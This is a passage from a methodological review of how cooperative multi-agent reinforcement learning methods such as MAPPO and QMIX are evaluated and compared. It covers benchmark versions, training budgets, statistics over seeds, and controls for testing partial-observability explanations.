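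Papers can use the same map name for different benchmarks. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) reports results under the names of the original SMAC maps, but runs all its experiments on SMACv2. If its QMIX scores lower than Hu and colleagues' on a map of the same name, a reader could blame the algorithm when the task was harder.

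Results also depend on the reward. SMAC normally rewards damage and kills during a battle, so agents can learn even from a battle they lose. Sparse rewards give them much less to learn from. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), IPPO won no battles on 3m, 2s3z or 6h_vs_8z under sparse rewards. Yu and colleagues' IPPO had won 100, 100 and 84.4 per cent on these maps. Partial observability is unlikely to explain the difference, since 3m is a simple battle of three marines against three.

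The same IPPO won some battles on SMACv2, even though SMACv2 is generally considered harder. One possible reason is that random teams and starting positions occasionally produce an easy battle, which gives the agents a first win to learn from. The paper does not test this.

### Steps, hours and stopping points

The ranking of two methods can depend on when training stops. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO and QMIX twice on each map, once after up to 10 million steps and once after the smaller number of steps used for RODE, an earlier method.

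| Map | MAPPO, shorter | QMIX, shorter | MAPPO, longer | QMIX, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 51.6 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z | 71.9 | 85.9 | 96.9 | 88.3 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 78.1 | 3.1 | 88.3 | 9.4 |

On MMM2 and 3s5z, QMIX leads at first and MAPPO then overtakes it, as expected if reusing stored episodes helps QMIX early in training. This explanation also fits the SMACv2 results, where QMIX learned faster and MAPPO was still improving at the end. On 6h_vs_8z, however, the shorter budget does not help QMIX, because reusing data helps little until the data contain successful behaviour.

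Counting hours instead of steps usually favours MAPPO. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded average training times for the same number of steps.

| Benchmark | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Warehouse | 46 hours | 12 hours |
| Spread | 15 hours | 3 hours |
| Overcooked | 86 hours | 28 hours |
| Pressure Plate | 22 hours | 7 hours |
| PettingZoo (image observations) | 40 hours | 82 hours |

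If training had stopped after 12 hours for both methods in the warehouse environment, QMIX would have completed only about a quarter of its steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute its longer training times to the replay buffer. MAPPO is slower on the image tasks, where the parallel games that normally speed it up work badly with a large image-processing network. Ellis and colleagues add that QMIX's buffer uses a lot of memory, so training both methods for the same number of steps does not mean they use the same computing resources.

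Running games in parallel also makes results harder to compare. If QMIX makes one update after each round of data collection, running eight games at once gives it one eighth as many updates for the same number of steps. Training finishes sooner, but the networks learn less from each step. A paper that reports only the number of steps leaves out this difference.

### Copied scores

Some papers copy a baseline's score instead of training the baseline again, so the score reflects the original experiment's game version, training length and settings. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that MAPPO did worse than IPPO, but they used copied MAPPO scores. The gap disappeared when Yu and colleagues trained both.

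Yu and colleagues copied scores from other papers for RODE on SMAC and for two Q-learning methods in Hanabi. They matched the number of training steps for RODE, but other differences remain. Their MAPPO and QMIX scores are safer to compare with each other because they trained both methods themselves.

### Which number represents a run

One failed run can lower a baseline's mean win rate substantially while barely changing its median, so papers that report different averages can give different results for the same method. On 6h_vs_8z, Yu and colleagues' IPPO had a median win rate of 84.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 33.3 points over six runs. Five runs at 84.4 per cent and one at zero would give about that spread, with a median of 84.4 and a mean of 70.3. A paper that reported the mean of those runs would show a win rate 14 points lower than one that reported the median.

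A mean can hide large differences between runs. In Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages, Papadopoulos and colleagues report a mean of 300 for QMIX, plus or minus 300. This suggests that some runs did very well and others earned nothing, in which case no run scored close to 300.

Scoring a run by its best evaluation gives a higher result than scoring it by a typical one. Suppose a trained policy wins 80 per cent of its battles and each evaluation consists of 32 battles. The median of ten evaluations will be close to 80 per cent, but the best of the ten will average about 90. Yu and colleagues score each run by the median of its last ten evaluations, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues use its best policy late in training. Hu and colleagues report the best median win rate, which may raise their QMIX result a little but could not raise it from 9 to 84 per cent.

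The blog version of their study also drops the highest and lowest scores, even when there are only three runs and this leaves just one. Dropping them doesn't change the median, but it makes the results look more consistent than they are.

The choice between return and win rate can affect how a method compares with a baseline. On SMACv2, *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found its method slightly ahead of QMIX in average return but about equal in win rate. The two metrics can differ because agents can earn more reward by doing more damage in battles they still lose.

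### Differences that remain, and the choice of maps

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, collected evaluation data from 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. QMIX was the most common algorithm, and its reported scores differed widely on several SMAC maps. On MMM2, the game version and the length of training explained some of the variation. Papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they reported, still had different scores, which suggests that unreported details also mattered. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty, so readers could not tell how much of a difference might be chance.

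The choice of maps can change a paper's conclusion even when the underlying scores are the same. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data for QMIX and VDN, with five runs on each of 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX performed better than VDN and learned faster. They then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in published work. On those six, the two algorithms performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

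## How to compare methods fairly and test an explanation of failure

A fair comparison shows which method scores higher but not why, because hidden information, a restrictive mixer and badly chosen settings can each produce the same low score. Telling these causes apart takes further experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Setting up the comparison

The following steps put MAPPO, QMIX and a new method on an equal footing.

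1. Choose the tasks before seeing any results, and take them from more than one benchmark.
2. Use the same version of each environment for every method, with the same reward, observations and time limit.
3. Give all agents the same inputs when they act, and give MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixer the same central information.
4. Train the baselines again instead of copying their scores. Check the code first on a task where earlier work reports good results.
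5. Give every method the same number of tuning trials, and include the settings that matter most for it.
6. Fix the number of training steps in advance and save the whole learning curve.
7. Test the chosen settings on seeds that played no part in tuning.
8. Publish the score of every run, with the settings and the code.

Comparing methods on several benchmarks is important because rankings on one do not reliably hold on others. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, many methods that had performed best on SMAC and football did worse than standard baselines on tasks without opponents. Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of each benchmark to name a minimum set of tasks that every paper must include, so that researchers cannot pick only the maps that favour their method.

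Even the time limit on episodes can change a result. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with single agents on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. The same algorithm looked much better and more consistent when each episode ended after 200 steps instead of 10,000, because the short limit hid how badly some runs got stuck.

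Tuning and final evaluation need separate seeds because tuning picks the setting with the best average, and the best of many noisy averages is usually too high. Patterson and colleagues recommend searching over settings with a few runs each, then testing the winner on new seeds. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting, though the search may have missed a better one by chance. They also advise putting extra effort into tuning the baselines, since researchers know their own method best. In one of their examples, a new algorithm seemed far better than DQN, a standard Q-learning method, until they retuned DQN for the task. Giving each method the same number of trials is not enough if the search leaves out a crucial setting, as happened with the length of QMIX's exploration.

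### What Agarwal and Gorsane and their colleagues recommend

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much chance affects conclusions drawn from a few runs. They trained five single-agent algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 video games in Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 training steps per game. They drew small sets of runs at random and recomputed the usual summary, the median score over the games. A reliable median required 50 to 100 runs per game, but most papers had used three or five. Some published medians were far too high or too low.

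The scoring rule mattered too. One paper had reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older baseline the same way, it scored far higher than that paper's method.

They recommend publishing all run scores and giving an interval with every summary. They advise against labeling results "significant" or "not significant", because a non-significant result does not prove that two methods are equal, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant.

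Gorsane and colleagues combined these tools with their survey of multi-agent papers into a standard protocol. Its defaults are as follows.

| Part | Default |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 2 million for off-policy methods such as QMIX, 20 million for on-policy methods such as MAPPO |
| Training runs | 10 per task |
| Evaluation during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final score | the best policy found in training, evaluated on 320 more episodes |
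| Summary of one task | mean return and win rate, with 95 per cent intervals |
| Summary of several tasks | interquartile mean, optimality gap, probability of improvement and performance profile |

The protocol gives MAPPO ten times as many steps as QMIX because MAPPO discards its data after each batch, and because modern simulators usually keep the running times similar. This is reasonable for comparing performance in a given time, but comparing how well the methods learn from limited data requires the same number of steps for both. Learning curves over the longer period let readers make either comparison. The default of two million steps, which Gorsane and colleagues chose partly to keep research affordable, is also short for the harder SMAC maps, where rankings have changed between shorter and longer training.

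Basing the final score on the best policy's results in new episodes keeps lucky earlier evaluations from inflating it, but still hides a collapse late in training. With one evaluation every 10,000 steps, this rule also picks MAPPO's best policy from 2,000 candidates and QMIX's from 200. Reporting the last policy's score as well would reveal both effects.

### Definitions of the four statistics

Suppose a method has $N$ runs on each of $M$ tasks, and $x_{m,r}$ is its score on task $m$ in run $r$. Returns from different tasks need a common scale before they can be averaged. Gorsane and colleagues set the lowest return of any method on a task to 0 and the highest to 1, so a method's scaled score depends on which other methods are compared. If two methods always get returns of 60 and 70 on a task, their scaled scores are 0 and 1. Adding a third method that always gets 0 changes them to 0.86 and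 1. Win rates already share a scale, so they do not need this step.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of all $MN$ scores and averages the rest. A few extreme runs hardly change it, and it uses more of the data than a median does.

A stratified bootstrap interval shows how much a summary might change with new runs. For each task, the program draws $N$ scores at random, with replacement, from that task's $N$ scores, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. The method is called "stratified" because it samples each task separately. The program computes the summary from all the draws and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

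In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, five to ten runs per game gave good confidence intervals for a summary of 26 games, but a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs. A paper that uses three StarCraft maps is closer to the single-game case. The intervals also don't show how a method would perform on new tasks, because every repetition uses the same tasks.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of method $X$ beats a random run of method $Y$ on the same task, averaged over tasks. For one task with $N$ runs of $X$ and $K$ runs of $Y$, it is

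$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}S(x_i,y_j),$$

where $S$ is 1 if $x_i$ is higher, 0 if it is lower and ½ if the two are equal. It ignores the size of the difference.

A performance profile is a curve that gives, for every threshold $\tau$, the share of runs that score above it:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[x_{m,r}>\tau].$$

If one method's curve is higher everywhere, it is better by any standard by which higher scores are better. If the curves cross, the choice depends on what matters to the user.

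The protocol's optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. Scores above the target count as a shortfall of zero.

### Ten invented seeds

The statistics can lead to different conclusions from the same data. The table gives invented win rates, in per cent, for a new method and a baseline on one map.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
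| New method | 82 | 78 | 85 | 10 | 80 | 74 | 88 | 6 | 76 | 81 |
| Baseline | 68 | 75 | 72 | 60 | 70 | 66 | 62 | 64 | 71 | 74 |
| Difference | +14 | +3 | +13 | −50 | +10 | +8 | +26 | −58 | +5 | +7 |

The new method is better on eight seeds and fails badly on two. A quarter of ten runs is 2.5, so the interquartile mean leaves out two runs at each end and counts the third run from each end at half weight.

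| | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| Median | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Interquartile mean | 78.6 | 68.6 |
| Share of runs above 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share of runs above 70 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of runs above 75 | 0.7 | 0 |

The baseline has the higher mean, but the new method leads by ten points on both the median and the interquartile mean. The new method's probability of improvement is 0.785 because it wins 78 of the 100 pairings and ties one. The last three rows are points on the performance profiles, which cross. Someone who can train several teams and keep the best would choose the new method, while someone limited to one training run might prefer the baseline.

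The bootstrap interval partly reflects the failures that the interquartile mean leaves out. In about a third of the repetitions, at least three of the ten draws are failed runs, so a failure enters the middle half. The interval for the new method therefore reaches down to about 44.

Patterson and colleagues criticise the interquartile mean because it removes rare but catastrophic failures, which conceals a real weakness. They saw such failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. Similarly, in *SUN* (2026), one version of an exploration method ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median, because it collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful across many tasks, where a few very easy or impossible ones would otherwise dominate.

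Ten runs can also miss a failure. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of DQN runs on a small navigation task did very badly, so a set of ten has a 60 per cent chance of including none of those runs. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few.

### Testing paired runs

For the table, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test from Tessera and colleagues' audit adds up the ranks of the negative differences. The two failures are the largest differences, with ranks 9 and 10, so the sum is 19. If neither method had an advantage, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ patterns of signs would be equally likely. The negative ranks add up to 19 or less in 221 of these patterns, so the one-sided p-value is 221/1,024, or 0.22. Eight wins out of ten are weak evidence here because the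 two losses are the largest differences.

The strongest possible result is a win on every seed. Only one of the $2^n$ possible sign patterns for $n$ seeds has no negative difference, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^n$.

| Seeds | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

In a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test with three paired seeds, no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the differences are. With five seeds, the new method must win on every seed. A method that wins on 80 per cent of seeds in the long run will do this in only about a third of experiments. With ten seeds, it can lose once, even by the largest margin, and still reach p = 0.042. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives guidelines for choosing the number of seeds for the t-test and the bootstrap test.

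Testing many tasks or methods requires more seeds, because each test is another chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) counts sign patterns in this way for a family of 24 comparisons with seven seeds each. For 24 one-sided tests, the correction would require a p-value below 0.0021, which takes at least nine seeds.

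Pairing two methods by seed helps only if a seed that is hard for one is also hard for the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{paired difference})=\mathrm{Var}(\text{unpaired difference})-\tfrac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two methods' scores on the same seed. If both methods vary equally and their correlation is 0.9, pairing cuts the variance to a tenth. Sharma measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulator, but the two versions there differed only in one policy instrument.

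MAPPO and QMIX share much less. They use random numbers at different points in training, so the same seed soon leads to different battles. Agarwal and colleagues found little correlation even between repeated runs of one algorithm with the same seeds, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. Patterson and colleagues suggest separate seeds for the agent and the environment, which at least keeps the starting conditions equal. Researchers can check the correlation in their own data before relying on pairing. Whether or not they pair runs, they should report an interval for the average difference with the p-value, to show how large the advantage might be.

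### Whether the advice has changed practice

Some recent work follows these recommendations. Tessera and colleagues used ten seeds and 32 evaluation episodes in their audit and reported interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals. *SACHI* (2026), which presents a new cooperative method, reports the mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap, all with bootstrap intervals.

Early evidence from the wider field was less encouraging. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended Gorsane and colleagues' survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022. QMIX's reported scores still varied widely except on easy maps, and papers reported the spread between runs no more often than before. The persistence of these problems doesn't show that researchers ignored Gorsane and colleagues' protocol, because it appeared only in September 2022, too late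 for most of these papers to follow.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that the apparent best algorithm depends on the metric, the data and the tuning budget. If any of these is chosen unfairly, better statistics, such as an interval around each score, will not correct the comparison.

### Controls for an explanation based on partial observability

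Once a baseline has clearly failed, each change below tests one explanation. The middle column names the explanation that predicts the change will improve the score.

| Change | Explanation that predicts an improvement | What else could improve the score |
|---|---|---|
| Retune, with everything else the same | the settings were poor | a lucky winner among many trials |
| Give agents the full state | agents lack information about the state | the state is easier to learn from than a history; the network is larger |
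| Let agents share observations at every step | a teammate has the missing information | agents can predict each other's choices; the network is larger |
| Replace memoryless policies with recurrent ones | earlier observations matter | the network can count steps; it has more parameters |
| Change MAPPO's critic from state to history-state | the state critic misjudges some actions, such as gathering information | the critic receives other useful features; the network is larger |
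| Replace QMIX's mixer with a richer one | the monotonic mixer ranks the wrong joint action first | the mixer has more parameters or is easier to train |

Retuning should come first because it is the only change that alters neither the method nor the information it receives. The other versions need retuning too, as shown by the experiments that removed the state from QMIX's mixer.

Giving agents the full state is the most direct test of whether partial observability causes a failure. If performance improves, the agents' histories may have lacked the necessary information, or the network may have failed to learn to extract it from them. To help rule out the effect of network size, the researcher can train a second set of agents with a dummy input, which has the same number of added features but takes their values from a different episode. If agents with the real state do much better than agents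 with the dummy, the content of the state matters.

Letting agents share observations helps locate the missing information. If the full state helps and sharing does not, the missing information is probably something no agent sees. If both help about equally, teammates probably have it between them. Sharing can also help when nothing important is hidden, because agents with identical inputs can work out what their teammates will do. These trained teams' scores are only lower bounds on the reference returns for the full state and for pooled histories, so differences between the scores do not measure the sensing and sharing gaps exactly.

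If agents do not improve when given the full state, the result is harder to interpret than an improvement, because a larger input can also make learning harder, as it did for MAPPO on some SMACv2 maps. If they still fail after careful tuning, hidden information does not fully explain the failure.

A test of memory should change only the policy, not the critic, and should give the memoryless agents the time step as an input. Giving the last few observations to a policy without a recurrent layer shows whether a short memory is enough.

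For the critic, varying $\lambda$ is a sharper test than adding the history. If the state critic's bias explains the history-state critic's lead, that lead should shrink as $\lambda$ approaches 1. If the lead stays the same, the additional features are a more likely cause.

A fair test of a richer mixer compares it with a monotonic mixer that has as many parameters. Varying the penalty in the hunting task provides a second check. If the monotonic constraint explains the failure, the richer mixer's lead should grow as the penalty rises.

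These controls examine why a baseline fails. Testing the claim that a new method is better *because* it handles partial observability also requires running both methods with the usual observations and again with the full state. If the claim is right, the new method's lead should be larger when information is hidden. If it leads by 15 points in both cases, its advantage comes from something else. The test is uninformative if both methods score close to 100 per cent with the full state, because the lead will then be small whatever its cause.

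### Reading a hypothetical paper

Suppose a paper tests a new method on a task where five robots search a building and each sees only its own room. The method is QMIX with a larger recurrent layer and an extra network that learns to predict the state from each robot's history. The paper reports mean success rates over three runs of 49 per cent for QMIX, 58 for MAPPO and 71 for the new method. The baselines used a library's default settings, while the new method used the best of 40 settings, chosen on the same three seeds. The paper concludes that both baselines fail because of partial observability and that the new method overcomes it.

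The paper does not establish that the new method is better than MAPPO. Three seeds cannot give a p-value below 0.125, and choosing the best of 40 settings could explain nearly all of the method's lead. Suppose all 40 settings have a true success rate of 58 per cent, the same as MAPPO, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and the best of 40 such averages will be about 12.5 points too high, so the paper would report a success rate of about 70 per cent.

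A single trained team is enough to show what success rate is possible under partial observability, however lucky its training was. If the best team succeeds in 76 per cent of 320 new episodes, then robots that each see only their own room can succeed about 76 per cent of the time, give or take five points. This also undermines the paper's explanation. MAPPO's average is some 18 points lower with the same observations, so missing information cannot account for that part of its failure, although partial observability may have made the task harder to learn.

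Suppose another group tunes QMIX and the new method equally, tests each version on ten new seeds, and gets these mean success rates.

| Version | QMIX | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own observations | 63 | 70 | 7 |
| Own observations, QMIX with the larger recurrent layer | 67 | 70 | 3 |
| Full state, both with the larger recurrent layer | 85 | 88 | 3 |

Equal tuning and new seeds reduce the lead over QMIX from 22 points to 7, and the larger recurrent layer accounts for 4 of those 7. The remaining 3 points may come from the state-prediction network, if the interval for the difference excludes zero. But the lead is the same when the robots see the full state, so there is no evidence that the network helps with hidden information in particular.

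QMIX gains 18 points when given the full state, which is evidence that partial observability matters in this task, either because agents lack information or because learning is harder. The results support the claim that the new method is slightly better than a well-tuned QMIX at searching this building, but they don't support claims about other tasks or about MAPPO, which the second group did not retrain.
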